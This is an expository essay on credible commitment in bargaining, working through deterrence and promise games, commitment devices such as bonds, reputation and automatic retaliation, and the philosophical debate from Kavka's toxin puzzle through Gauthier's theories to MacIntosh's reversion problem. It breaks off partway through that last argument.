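# Functional decision theory and credible commitment in AI bargaining: whether threats and promises require changing one's preferences

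## Why threats and promises are hard to believe

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, threats and promises are ways of influencing people by telling them in advance how one will respond to what they do. A landlord threatens to sue, a customer promises to pay next month, and a government warns that it will answer an invasion with war. Such announcements work only if the other side believes them, and it often has good reason to doubt them, because following through would do the speaker more harm than good when the time comes. Economists and political scientists call this the problem of credible commitment. Philosophers have argued over the related question of whether an agent who wants only the best outcome could rationally follow through, or would first have to want something else. Both questions also arise for artificial agents that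 bargain, since others may be able to inspect or copy their decision-making programs.

A *threat* is an undertaking to harm the other side, usually at a cost to oneself, unless it complies. A *promise* is an undertaking to benefit the other side, at a cost to oneself, if it complies. This cost makes threats and promises hard to believe. Someone who warns that he will fight if attacked, and who would fight anyway, is only informing others of his incentives. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) distinguishes such warnings from a threat, made only to deter, of an act that the threatener would have no incentive to perform either before or after the event. *Follow-through* means carrying out a threat or keeping a promise when the time comes. A threat or promise is *credible* if a well-informed other side has reason to expect follow-through. A *commitment* is anything that settles an agent's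 later action in advance, whether or not the agent will then gain by it.

An agent's *preferences* are its ranking of outcomes. Game theorists represent them with numbers, called payoffs or utilities, and assume that the agent tries to maximize its average payoff. Two small games illustrate the problem.

### The deterrence game

A defender holds something that a challenger wants to take. The challenger moves first and either attacks or leaves the defender alone. If it attacks, the defender either yields or retaliates, and retaliation hurts both.

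| What happens | Defender gets | Challenger gets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 0 |
| Attack, defender yields | 0 | 50 |
| Attack, defender retaliates | -20 | -100 |

Before the game starts, the defender announces that it will retaliate against any attack. The standard way to judge whether this threat is believable is *backward induction*, which means working from the last move to the first. The defender moves last, and only if the challenger attacks. At that point yielding gives the defender 0 and retaliating gives it -20, so it yields. The challenger can work this out beforehand, so it does not believe the threat. It expects 0 from staying away and 50 from attacking, so it attacks. The defender ends with 0 instead of the 100 it would have received without an attack, even though it could have inflicted a loss of 100 on the challenger.

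The threat to retaliate can be part of a Nash equilibrium, the most common solution concept in game theory, which requires only that each side's plan be the best available given the other's. "Never attack" and "retaliate if attacked" meet this requirement. The challenger does best to stay away from a defender who would retaliate, and the defender loses nothing by planning to retaliate because no attack ever comes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains, with a different example, that a Nash equilibrium takes no account of what would happen at points that play never reaches. Subgame perfect equilibrium, a stricter concept, requires each player's plan to be the best one from every point in the game onwards, even those that nobody expects to reach. The plan to retaliate does not meet this stricter requirement, because retaliating is not the defender's best choice once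 an attack has happened.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri and others have found a paradox in backward induction. In longer games, it can require a player to reason about a late stage that rational players would never have reached, while still assuming that everyone is rational. The objection does not apply to the deterrence game, because the defender moves only once, at the end, and can see that 0 is more than -20 without assuming anything about how the challenger thinks.

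A threat can deter even if the challenger thinks it is probably a bluff. If the challenger thinks the defender will retaliate with probability p, attacking is worth 50(1 - p) - 100p to it, which is positive only when p is below one third. If the challenger would lose 200 from retaliation instead of 100, the threshold falls to one fifth. Schelling concluded that a threat is never too large to deter, unless its size makes people stop believing it. That exception is important because larger retaliation usually does more harm to the side that carries it out.

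In the best-known case, from the Cold War, NATO threatened under the doctrine of Massive Retaliation to answer a Soviet incursion into Western Europe with nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The French, among others, doubted that the United States would risk a general nuclear war to defend Paris. Slantchev (2005), in *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment*, calls this a dynamic commitment problem, in which an actor has an interest today in committing to an action that it will have no interest in taking tomorrow. Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, gives a much smaller example, in which a customer threatens to complain about bad service. The customer's payoff is -1 from complaining and 1 from keeping quiet, so the company expects silence and provides bad service, which gives it a payoff of 2 instead of the 1 it would get from good service.

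### The promise game

Promises are hard to believe for the same reason as threats. A seller can ship goods that cost it 20 and are worth 50 to a buyer. The buyer promises to pay 30 after delivery, but no court will enforce the debt and the two will never deal with each other again.

| What happens | Buyer gets | Seller gets |
|---|---|---|
| Goods shipped, buyer pays | 20 | 10 |
| Goods shipped, buyer does not pay | 50 | -20 |
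| No trade | 0 | 0 |

The reasoning again starts from the last move. Once the buyer has the goods, paying leaves it with 20 and not paying leaves it with 50, so it does not pay. The seller foresees a loss of 20 and does not ship. Both end with 0, although a completed trade would have given them 30 in total. A seller who puts the chance of payment at q expects 10q - 20(1 - q) from shipping, so it ships only if q is above two thirds. With these payoffs, the promise has to be twice as believable as the threat before it has any effect, but other payoffs could give a different ratio.

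In *The fundamental problem of exchange*, the economic historian Greif (2000) calls the structure of this game a one-sided prisoner's dilemma. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, so both betray and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Here only one player can gain by betrayal, but that is enough to stop the trade. Greif argues that nearly all exchange has this structure, because some time passes between one side's performance and the other's. A lender hands over the money before the borrower repays it, and a worker does the work before the employer pays the wage. Greif concludes that when people cannot commit, they forgo trades that would have left everyone better off.

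The person hurt by the lack of a commitment may be the one who would have broken it. In Schelling's example, a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner but needs a convincing promise that the prisoner won't inform on him. The prisoner would gladly give up the freedom to go to the police but has no way to do so. Before the goods are shipped, the buyer in the promise game would likewise gladly give up the ability to cheat, because it gets 0 if it can cheat and 20 if it cannot.

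### Kept promises and executed threats

In both games, an agent gains by being believed and then has a reason not to follow through. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, points to a difference: an agent who makes a threat bears a loss if the threat fails, while an agent who makes a promise bears one if the promise succeeds. A defender whose threat deters everyone never has to retaliate, but a buyer whose promise persuades the seller has to hand over 30 every time.

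In one respect, threats are harder to justify than promises. A buyer who keeps its promise to pay ends up with 20, compared with 0 if it had promised nothing. It would have gained more by cheating, but it is still better off for having made and kept the promise. A defender who carries out a threat that failed to deter the challenger ends up with -20. That is worse than if it had never made the threat, because the challenger would then have attacked and the defender would have yielded, leaving it with 0.

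The defender can still justify its threat as a good bet. If a defender committed to retaliating is attacked anyway with probability r, its expected payoff is 100(1 - r) - 20r, or 100 - 120r. This is more than the 0 an uncommitted defender gets as long as r is below five sixths, so a threat can be worth making even if it will probably fail. But this calculation applies only before an attack, because once attacked, the defender knows it has lost the bet. The buyer doesn't need to justify its promise this way. Once it binds itself to pay, it gets 20 if the seller ships, and it gets 0 and owes nothing if the seller doesn't.

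Threats and promises also differ in whether anyone else wants the commitment kept. Once a threat has failed, as Schelling observed, its purpose is gone and "only the commitment exists to motivate fulfillment". Both sides would then prefer to let it lapse, because if it is carried out the challenger loses 100 and the defender loses 20. When the buyer's payment falls due, the seller, who shipped relying on the promise, wants it kept. So if keeping a promise is rational because the whole plan was worthwhile, it does not automatically follow that carrying out a failed threat is rational too.

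### How commitment becomes bargaining power

Threats and promises matter in bargaining because they can decide who gets what. Suppose two sides can divide 100 between them if they agree on how. What each side gets if bargaining fails is called the *disagreement point*, and here it is 0 for both. Any division that gives each side something is better for both than failure. As Schelling pointed out, this does little to determine which division they will choose, because whatever share one side insists on, it would accept less rather than get nothing, and the other side knows this.

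Early bargaining theory avoided this difficulty by leaving out tactics. Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) assumes two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's tastes. Nash's solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Ray and Vohra (2024) restate a gain as a payoff net of the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they fail to agree. If there is 100 to divide and neither side gets anything without a deal, each gets 50. If the first side could get 20 elsewhere, it would get 60 and the other 40.

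That formula leaves room for threats. If the first side could arrange for failure to leave the other side 40 worse off and itself 10 worse off, Nash's solution would move to 65 for the first side and 35 for the second. Nash took up threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). But once talks have broken down, the first side has no apparent reason to lose 10 just to hurt the other, since there is nothing left to negotiate. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Myerson (2009) recounts the game theorist Reinhard Selten's 1964 observation that cooperative game theory had assumed such problems away. Selten and John Harsanyi, who did much to rebuild game theory around these problems, later credited Schelling as the first to show how much depends on the ability to make firm commitments.

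A binding commitment can change how two sides divide a sum. Suppose they are dividing 100, and one side announces that it will take 80 or nothing. The announcement alone is worthless, because if the other side offers 50, the announcer will take it rather than get nothing. But if the first side is visibly bound to demand 80 and cannot accept less, the other side has to choose between 20 and nothing, and takes the 20. The first side gains 30 over an equal split because it cannot settle for less, which is what Schelling meant when he said that in bargaining "weakness is often strength". An extra option never leaves a person worse off when she is dealing only with nature, since she can ignore it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article stresses that it can hurt her once others adjust their behaviour to the options they can see.

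The result depends on whether the other side sees the commitment in time and whether it has already made its own. If both sides are bound to demand 80, both get nothing. The result also depends on what the other side wants. Schelling acknowledged that someone faced with such a demand might be angry enough to refuse out of spite, and anyone who valued refusing at more than 20 would refuse.

### What the last mover wants, and what others foresee

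If the defender in the deterrence game is vengeful, its threat may be credible, but then the payoffs in the table are wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a utility function as representing everything a player cares about, selfish or not, so spite and any concern for reputation belong in the payoffs. A defender who would get more than 20 units of satisfaction from revenge prefers retaliating to yielding and is playing a different game. Players who hope to escape a bad outcome in this way are, in the article's phrase, "turning themselves into different agents". Schelling noticed that a threatener can pretend to a thirst for revenge that outweighs the damage to himself, though the pretence probably comes most easily to people who really have it.

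For a defender with no thirst for revenge, the case for yielding rests on *causal decision theory* (CDT), which holds that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. When the defender moves, the attack has already happened. Retaliation cannot prevent it and will only cause a loss. The buyer with the goods in its warehouse can reason in the same way, because withholding payment cannot change the seller's decision to deliver them.

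Yet in both games the first mover acts on a guess about the second. Call an agent a *predictor* if it forecasts another's choice, with some error rate, and acts on the forecast. A predictor might be a shrewd judge of character or a computer running a copy of the program it is trying to forecast. The more accurately the challenger predicts, the more closely its decision to attack tracks how the defender would respond, and the more a defender loses by being the kind that yields. A defender who follows CDT can understand this beforehand and would give something up to commit itself not to yield. But when its turn comes, the forecast and the attack are already in the past, so it yields.

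There are four main proposals for what such an agent should do. It can bind itself externally, with a contract or other arrangement that penalises backing down or makes it impossible. It can resolve to follow through and then do so, if it is rational to keep a resolution that was worth making. It can change its preferences so that it will want to retaliate or pay when the time comes. This is *preference revision*, which means adopting new preferences because having them serves the old ones. Or it can keep its preferences and choose a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation it might meet. *Functional decision theory* (FDT) belongs to this last proposal. According to FDT, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or somebody predicts it, including in the challenger's forecast and the defender's own reply.

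## The view that only outside constraints make a commitment credible

On the standard view in game theory, which causal decision theory supports, an agent should judge each choice by what that choice can still affect. By that standard, the defender should yield once attacked, because retaliating would only lower its payoff by 20. In *Strategic Equilibrium*, Van Damme (2002) describes backward induction as the idea that rational players look ahead and pursue their goals "no matter what happened in the past". He adds that it is irrational to expect a rational player to carry out an action that does not serve its goals.

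On this view, it can be rational for a defender to commit itself to retaliating against an attack. A challenger who sees that the defender will be forced to retaliate will stay away, which can give the defender an excellent reason to bind itself. It has to do so before the challenger moves, because a defender that is still free to choose after an attack has no reason to retaliate.

Selten stated the view formally in 1965 as a requirement, now called subgame perfection, which the plan to retaliate fails. A *subgame* starts at a point where the player about to move knows everything that has happened, and it includes everything that can follow. The defender's decision after an attack is a subgame. Plans are subgame perfect if they form an equilibrium in every subgame. Selten first called such plans "perfect", but he renamed them in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points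 in Extensive Games* (1975) because he had found a stricter requirement that better deserved the old name. He also pointed out that a table listing only complete plans and their payoffs cannot show whether an equilibrium is subgame perfect. The deterrence game would have the same table if both sides had to choose at the same moment, and then the defender would never face a decision after an attack.

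Planning to retaliate leaves the defender no worse off than planning to yield only if an attack is certain not to come. If there is a one per cent chance that the challenger attacks by mistake, planning to retaliate is worth 98.8 to the defender and planning to yield is worth 99. This comparison assumes that the defender's plan doesn't affect the chance of an attack. On the standard view, this assumption is correct because nothing the defender does after an attack can change how likely the attack was.

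### Posting a bond

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, argued that a threat must involve some commitment, real or fake, to be more than an attempt at suggestion. A man who threatens to blow up himself and his companion if the companion doesn't close the window will persuade nobody unless he has left himself no choice. One way to do this is to make backing down worse for himself.

Suppose the defender deposits a sum with a third party, who keeps it if the defender yields to an attack.

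| | No bond | Bond of 15 | Bond of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's payoff from yielding | 0 | -15 | -25 |
| Defender's payoff from retaliating | -20 | -20 | -20 |
| What the defender does if attacked | Yields | Yields | Retaliates |
| What the challenger does | Attacks | Attacks | Stays away |
| What the defender ends up with | 0 | -15 | 100 |

Any bond above 20 makes retaliation the defender's better choice, so the challenger stays away and the defender gets the bond back. A bond below 20 is worse than none, because the defender still yields and also loses the bond. Schelling found the same kind of threshold in his games. In one of them, the first player needs a penalty of at least 3 to make its threat credible, and the second needs at least 4. If the only available penalties lie between 3 and 4, the first player wins because the second cannot commit to a large enough penalty.

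The buyer in the promise game gains 30 by not paying, so it needs a bond of more than 30. An enforceable contract serves the same purpose, with a court in place of the bondholder. Schelling noted that enforcement requires an authority able to punish and a way to tell whether punishment is due, and that disarmament agreements can fail if either is missing. Hostages are an old substitute, but the other side has to know how much the hostage is worth to the giver. For example, a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to convince the enemy that he cares about her.

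A bond can also fail because its parties can agree to cancel it, which the table does not show. After an attack, the holder of the 25 gets nothing if the defender retaliates, so the holder gains from accepting any payment to cancel the bond, and the defender would pay up to 20. If the two can talk in time, they will cancel it, and a challenger who foresees this will attack. Schelling described the problem in his 1956 essay, using the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer bets a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000, which should force the seller to accept that price. But the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to call off the bet. Schelling's remedies were to bet with so many people that approaching them all costs too much, or to use a firm whose business depends on never renegotiating.

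### Staking a reputation

Reputation works like a bond, because a defender who yields loses credibility with everyone watching. If yielding today would encourage later attacks in which the defender loses more than 20 in total, retaliating is the better choice. An insurance company's threat to sue is more believable than a private motorist's because the company will also have to deal with future accidents.

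The audience can include the opponent. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, explained American commitments during the Cold War largely in this way. He argued that if the United States let the Soviet Union frighten it out of Berlin, Soviet leaders would stop believing its threats elsewhere, so its reputation with those leaders mattered most. Schelling also warned that if Congress passed a solemn resolution for every small territory it wanted the Soviets to leave alone, these pledges would lose their value.

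Slantchev says that reputation requires players to care enough about the future, that they must expect to keep dealing with each other for a long time, and that behaviour in one matter must affect what people expect in others. He adds that these conditions are hard to meet. A defender's concern for its reputation won't deter a stranger whom the defender will never meet again if nobody else is watching.

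Cooperation can break down even in a long relationship if both sides know which round is the last. Schelling suggested that two parties can build trust by dividing a large exchange into small steps, so that neither risks much at once. Slantchev tests this idea in a stylised game in which Israel gives up land in stages and the Palestinians respond by reducing terrorism. Completing the process would give each side a payoff of 5, but at the last step Israel can get 6 by stopping, which would leave the Palestinians with 3. The Palestinians therefore do better to stop one step earlier and take 4. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step, so Israel never starts, and the two sides end with 1 and 0. Slantchev expects real parties, who are unsure of each other's incentives, to get through a few steps before one of them stops.

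### Removing the choice

A commitment can be credible without a penalty for backing down if the agent has no way to back down. Armies have burned bridges behind them so that the enemy could see they had to fight. *The Art of Commitment* gives the example of Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader, who moved many of his best troops to the island of Quemoy, close to the Communist mainland. Evacuating them under fire would have been so difficult that they would have had little choice but to resist an attack.

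Slantchev uses a crisis game to work out how much a side can gain by giving up its ability to back down. Two sides decide at the same time whether to escalate. A side that escalates alone gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both escalate, each loses 5, and if neither does, nothing changes. In the equilibrium that Slantchev finds most reasonable, each side escalates one time in five and gets -0.2 on average. But if one side first visibly destroys its own ability to back down, the other will give way and lose 1 rather than escalate and lose 5, so the first side gets 1.

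Automatic retaliation applies the same idea to the deterrence game. Suppose the defender installs a machine that retaliates against any attack and that nobody can switch off. This removes the row of the table in which the defender yields. The challenger now chooses between 0 and -100, so it stays away, and the defender gets 100. Unlike a bond, the machine does not make retaliation attractive. A defender under attack would still prefer to yield, but could not.

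Governments have tried to make military responses nearly automatic through standing orders. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government ordered it, and to treat any order to stop as false. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Schelling granted that such displays can impress people but did not want the American government to depend on them.

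The machine could go off by mistake. Slantchev observes that a warning system sensitive enough to catch a real attack will sometimes react to something harmless, such as a falling satellite. If the defender lost 10,000 from retaliating instead of 20, as it might in a nuclear war, a one per cent chance of a false alarm would reduce the average value of the machine to -1, which is worse than having no machine. During the Cold War the United States kept bombers in the air that would fly towards their targets in a crisis. To guard against accidents, they were to wait outside Soviet territory and turn back unless explicitly ordered to attack. This was safer, but it gave the decision back to people, who might decide not to attack.

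### Leaving something to chance

Some threats are so large that hardly anyone would believe a government would choose to carry them out. *The Strategy of Conflict* offers a solution, which Schelling called the "threat that leaves something to chance." The threatener creates a situation that neither side fully controls and that may end in disaster. A limited war between great powers is such a threat because accident, panic or misunderstanding could turn it into a general war that neither government wanted.

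Suppose an attack in the deterrence game sets off a crisis that has a 40 per cent chance of ending in retaliation, whatever the defender then wants, and otherwise ends with the defender yielding. The challenger expects to lose 10 by attacking, so this smaller threat still deters it. If it attacks anyway, the defender loses 8 on average, instead of the 20 it would lose if retaliation were certain. But the defender has to arrange the risk beforehand, because once attacked it would prefer no risk.

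Schelling explained the role of American soldiers in Europe partly in these terms. About 7,000 of them were stationed in Berlin, far too few to hold off the Soviet army. But he wrote that they could die in a way that guaranteed that "the action cannot stop there". He compared Western forces in Europe to a series of trip wires, each connected to a device that might or might not set off a general war.

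A random threat can add very little, depending on the payoffs. Slantchev gives an example in which the defender does not know whether the challenger is tough enough to attack regardless. If resisting an attack meant certain war, the defender would resist only if it thought the chance of a tough challenger was below 80 per cent. If the defender reduced the risk of war to just over 80 per cent, the lowest risk that still deters a weaker challenger, it would resist even when the chance of a tough challenger was as high as 83 per cent.

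### Whether a threat must hurt its target more

Slantchev argues, against a common view, that a threat can be credible even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. He uses a simplified model of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the United States blockades Cuba and the Soviet Union decides whether to run the blockade. In the model, the Americans would lose 10 from war and the Soviets only 5. The Soviets would lose 2 by backing down, so they prefer that to war. The Americans would lose 15 by letting Soviet ships through, so they would fight. The threat works even though war would hurt the Americans twice as much, because each side compares only its own losses under different courses of action.

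Schelling had made the same point in 1960 against the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. He also saw some truth in the popular belief, because when threats can fail by mistake, what the threatener stands to lose affects whether the threat is worth making. If the defender lost 200 by retaliating instead of 20, a bond of more than 200 would still make its threat credible, and the challenger would still face a loss of 100. But the threat would be worth making only if the chance of an attack despite it were below one third, instead of below five sixths.

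### When no device is available

All of these devices have to be in place and known to the other side before it decides what to do. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will poison the atmosphere if a nuclear bomb explodes on its soil, but fails to tell the Americans. An agent also has to foresee which threats it will need and define them precisely enough that the other side cannot get around them. Slantchev describes how a challenger can advance in steps too small to trigger the response. When East Germany built the Berlin Wall, Western governments were clearly committed to defending West Berlin but only vaguely to the city as a whole. They chose the less demanding reading of their obligations and left the wall standing.

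A commitment device is not always available. Schelling remarked that whether the house buyer can bind himself may depend on who he and the seller are, where they live, and whether the courts enforce bets. Supporters of functional decision theory also object that precommitment is often burdensome and impractical.

A supporter of the standard view can answer that the defender is unlucky, not irrational. A defender without a bond, like one without an army, does worse because it lacks a useful resource. Once attacked, it takes the best outcome still open to it, which is 0 instead of -20. Even if challengers target it because they know it will choose sensibly, that doesn't show that it chooses badly.

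The comparison with an army is less convincing when the challenger is a good predictor. Suppose two defenders have the same resources and preferences, and neither has a commitment device. One would retaliate if attacked and the other would yield. The challenger attacks only the second, solely because of how that defender makes decisions. On the standard view, the first defender is lucky to have a useful disposition, but it would still be acting irrationally if it ever had to retaliate. That leaves open whether an agent could reach the same disposition by reasoning well, without a commitment device.

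## The view that a rational agent can resolve to follow through

A defender with no bond and no automatic machine could still try to resolve to retaliate. If it succeeded, and the challenger could tell, it would get the same 100 as a defender with a large enough bond. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent can sincerely intend to do something it expects to have no reason to do, and about whether it should act on that intention.

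### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Gregory Kavka (1983) imagined a billionaire who offers someone a million dollars for intending to drink a toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a reliable brain scanner detects at midnight that she intends to drink it the following afternoon, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning. Once she has the money, she is free to change her mind and keep it without drinking the toxin.

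She would happily be ill for a day in return for a million dollars. By the afternoon, though, the money will either be in her account or not, and drinking the toxin will only make her ill. She knows this at midnight. If she plans to form the intention and drop it later, she does not intend to drink. The contract also forbids outside help, so she cannot hire someone to kill her if she backs out, or a hypnotist to implant the intention.

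Kavka concluded that people cannot form intentions at will, because an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting. Someone who sees no reason to drink the toxin, and a good reason not to, cannot intend to drink it, much as she cannot believe something just because she would benefit from believing it. Kavka also concluded that reasons for intending to do something can differ from reasons for doing it. When they do, people judge the intention by two conflicting standards, the effects of having it and whether the intended act makes sense.

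Kavka had found the same conflict in nuclear deterrence. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) describes a nation that can probably prevent a devastating attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, since spies would discover a bluff. Retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons against it. Kavka argued that it would be right for the nation to form the intention but wrong to act on it. He also argued that a fully rational and moral agent could not form the intention, because such an agent's intentions follow its view of what it has reason to do. The agent would first have to corrupt itself, perhaps through a re-education programme that changed its values and therefore its preferences.

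### Gauthier's first theory

In a 1984 paper on deterrence and in his book *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that an agent could keep its preferences and still follow through. *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (MacIntosh, 2013) summarises the theory in two rules. An intention is rational if forming it gives the agent the highest expected payoff. An action is rational if it was rational to intend it.

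The buyer in the promise game gets 20 if it sincerely intends to pay and the seller can see this, and 0 otherwise. On this view, it is therefore rational for the buyer to form the intention, and so to pay. The same reasoning applies to the defender's threat, which is worth making as long as r, the chance that the challenger attacks anyway, is below five sixths. The defender should then form the intention to retaliate, and if the challenger does attack, it should retaliate and accept the loss of 20.

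*Morals by Agreement* applies this reasoning to the prisoner's dilemma. Gauthier wanted to show that people with no moral motives would still have reason to keep fair agreements. He described a "constrained maximizer", who cooperates with others of the same disposition and betrays everyone else. If people can see each other's dispositions, constrained maximizers gain from cooperating with one another, and cheats cannot exploit them.

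Gauthier and Kavka agreed that nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational. Gauthier's argument for the second rule is that, since intending to retaliate is rational, retaliating must be rational too. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, observes that this looks like arguing that something must be true because it would be useful if it were. An opponent can also start from the premise that retaliating is irrational and conclude that intending to retaliate must be irrational too.

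In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, the philosopher David Lewis (1984) thought that a defender could be right to form the intention to carry out a threat and wrong to act on it. He saw no contradiction in this, because forming an intention and carrying it out are different acts. The view is consistent, but it doesn't help a defender whose challenger can predict that the defender will agree with Lewis that acting on the intention is wrong, and will therefore yield.

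Derek Parfit objects to Gauthier's first theory with an example in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001). Two people who can read each other's dispositions live on a desert island. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The victim's only defence is to become someone who ignores threats, and the victim can reasonably expect this to work. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to kill them both unless the victim hands over a coconut. On Gauthier's first theory, the victim should refuse, even knowing that they will both die. Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later changed his theory.

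### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen defended a related position, most fully in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He contrasted two kinds of agent that can foresee their own later temptations. A sophisticated chooser treats its later choices as facts to plan around, so it adopts only plans it will still want to carry out. In the promise game, it would look for a bond and give up if it found none. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out because it has resolved to, even though it would choose differently if it were starting afresh. It would promise to pay and then pay. McClennen's main argument for resolute choice is that resolute agents do better by their own standards.

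It is less clear whether a resolute agent keeps its preferences. MacIntosh thinks that agents in these situations should change what they want, and says in *Preference's Progress* (1991) that this proposal can be read as an elaboration of McClennen's view. Mele's *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996) criticises both McClennen's and Gauthier's answers to Kavka.

### Gauthier's second theory

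In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) kept his defence of promises but withdrew his defence of threats. His main example, adapted from David Hume, has the same structure as the promise game. Two farmers would each do better if they harvested together, but one farmer's crops ripen first. He is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once his neighbour has helped him, he gains nothing by helping in return. If he judges each act only by its consequences from that moment on, both will harvest alone.

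A supporter of the standard view might advise the first farmer to talk himself into falsely believing that he will have good reason to help. Gauthier replied that this belief could be true. He proposed judging a way of deliberating by all the effects of using it, including the opportunities it creates and the acts it recommends. A farmer whose way of deliberating lets him promise sincerely gets his neighbour's help. Gauthier concluded that this is the rational way to deliberate, and that the acts it recommends are therefore rational too. He thought it a mistake to accept a theory on which reasoning well defeats the reasoner's own aim when another theory avoids this.

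The same argument led Gauthier to say that one should drink the toxin. He thought it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". He imagined someone who wins the million by spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a time lock that will release the toxin in the morning. Most people would agree that this was worth doing, and Gauthier argued that deciding to drink must be better, since it wins the same money without the unpleasant night.

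Some commitments are foolish, however, so Gauthier needed a rule for when to abandon them. Under his rule, when the time comes to act, the agent compares how well it can do by keeping its commitment with how well it would have done if it had never made any such commitment. If keeping it is at least as good, the agent should do so. Otherwise it is free to do whatever is best from then on.

| | Buyer's promise | Defender's threat, after an attack |
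|---|---|---|
| Payoff from following through | 20 | -20 |
| Payoff from backing out | 50 | 0 |
| Payoff if it had never committed | 0 | 0 |
| First theory | Pay | Retaliate, if r was below five sixths |
| Second theory | Pay | Yield |

The rule compares following through with making no commitment, and ignores better commitments the agent might have made. Gauthier gave the example of a buyer who offers $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50. If it is worth $100 to the buyer, he should still pay in full. Nobody would trust a buyer who paid only when he still thought he had offered the lowest possible price.

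Gauthier treats threats differently from promises because a defender learns, when the challenger attacks anyway, that making the threat left it worse off. A buyer who receives the goods learns only that its promise worked. A defender who knows in advance that retaliating would be irrational cannot sincerely threaten to retaliate, so on this theory it gets 0.

MacIntosh doubts that this difference matters so much. An agent who follows through always gives up something it could have had, and in these two games the buyer gives up more, 30 against the defender's 20. MacIntosh asks why, if that sacrifice doesn't make it irrational to pay, a similar one should make it irrational to retaliate. The buyer is still better off than if it had never promised. But that compares its position with a past that did not happen, and the defender has a consideration of its own, because it also loses something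 by refusing to threaten. If the chance of an attack despite the threat is one per cent, a defender who cannot threaten gives up 98.8 on average to avoid a small risk of losing 20.

Gauthier accepted that under his theory an agent sometimes cannot form an intention that would benefit it. He argued that this is because a rational agent cannot intend an irrational act. MacIntosh answers that Gauthier is assuming retaliation is irrational, which is what the two theories disagree about.

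### A promise that works only 80 per cent of the time

The second theory also rules out some promises. In another of Gauthier's examples, a farmer wants his neighbour's help and would have 5 without it. If he gets the help and returns it, he has an 80 per cent chance of ending up with 8 and a 20 per cent chance of ending up with 0. Promising to return the help whatever happens therefore has an expected value of 6.4, compared with 5 for going without. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise leaves him with less than if he had never made it. Under the second theory, he should then break the promise, so he cannot sincerely make it.

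The farmer could promise to return the help only if he is lucky. His neighbour gets 10 if he returns the help, 0 if he does not, and 9 if she refuses to help. The limited promise would give her 8 on average, so she refuses. The farmer ends up with 5 and the neighbour with 9, although an unconditional promise would have given them 6.4 and 10 on average.

MacIntosh describes a version in which the uncertainty is about what the other side will do. Suppose the seller in the promise game will ship with 80 per cent probability, but only if the buyer is certain to pay 30 whether or not the goods arrive. The expected value of committing is 0.8 × 20 - 0.2 × 30, or 10, for the buyer. But one time in five the buyer pays 30 for nothing, when it would have had 0 if it had never committed.

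MacIntosh points out that this has the structure of a threat, although most people would call it a promise. The buyer, like the defender, makes a commitment that is worthwhile on average but sometimes turns out badly, and when it does, following through only makes things worse. So the second theory really separates commitments that leave the agent better off whenever it has to honour them from commitments that benefit it only on average. Many ordinary promises benefit people only on average, since they often have to keep their word after circumstances have changed for the worse.

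Gauthier tried to justify carrying out some threats by evaluating whole policies. A firm might adopt a policy of retaliating against every competitor that cuts its prices. In a particular case, retaliating may leave the firm worse off than if it had not made that threat, but still better off than if it had never adopted the policy. The firm should then retaliate, according to the second theory's rule applied to the policy.

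Suppose the defender plays the deterrence game against ten challengers who never hear about one another, and has a policy of threatening them all. Nine stay away and one attacks. If the defender retaliates, it ends up with 880. Without the policy, all ten would have attacked and it would have ended up with 0, so retaliating now passes the test. If retaliating lowered the defender's payoff by 10,000, it would end up 9,100 worse off than with no policy, so it could not sincerely make the threat. Gauthier called such threats "apocalyptic" and concluded that a rational agent cannot make them. He also suspected that threats might never be rational in a world of fully rational people, who might respond with a policy of resisting them.

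It is hard to see why the defender's gains from the other nine challengers should determine how it responds to the tenth. The defender keeps that 900 whether or not it retaliates, and retaliating still leaves it 20 worse off.

### The reversion problem

MacIntosh argues that this difficulty defeats both of Gauthier's theories, even for simple promises. In *Preference's Progress*, he sets out what he later called the reversion problem. In the promise game, the argument is as follows.

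1. Before the seller decides, the buyer wants the highest payoff it can get. Being disposed to pay would bring it 20 instead of 0, so it adopts that disposition.
2. Suppose the seller sees this and ships the goods. The disposition can no longer influence the seller, and its only remaining effect would be to make the buyer hand over 30.
3. The buyer still wants the highest payoff it can get. The test that told it to adopt the disposition now tells it to switch to a disposition not to pay, which would leave it with 50 instead of 20.
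4. The seller can work this out in advance, so it does not ship. The buyer's resolution had no force to begin with.

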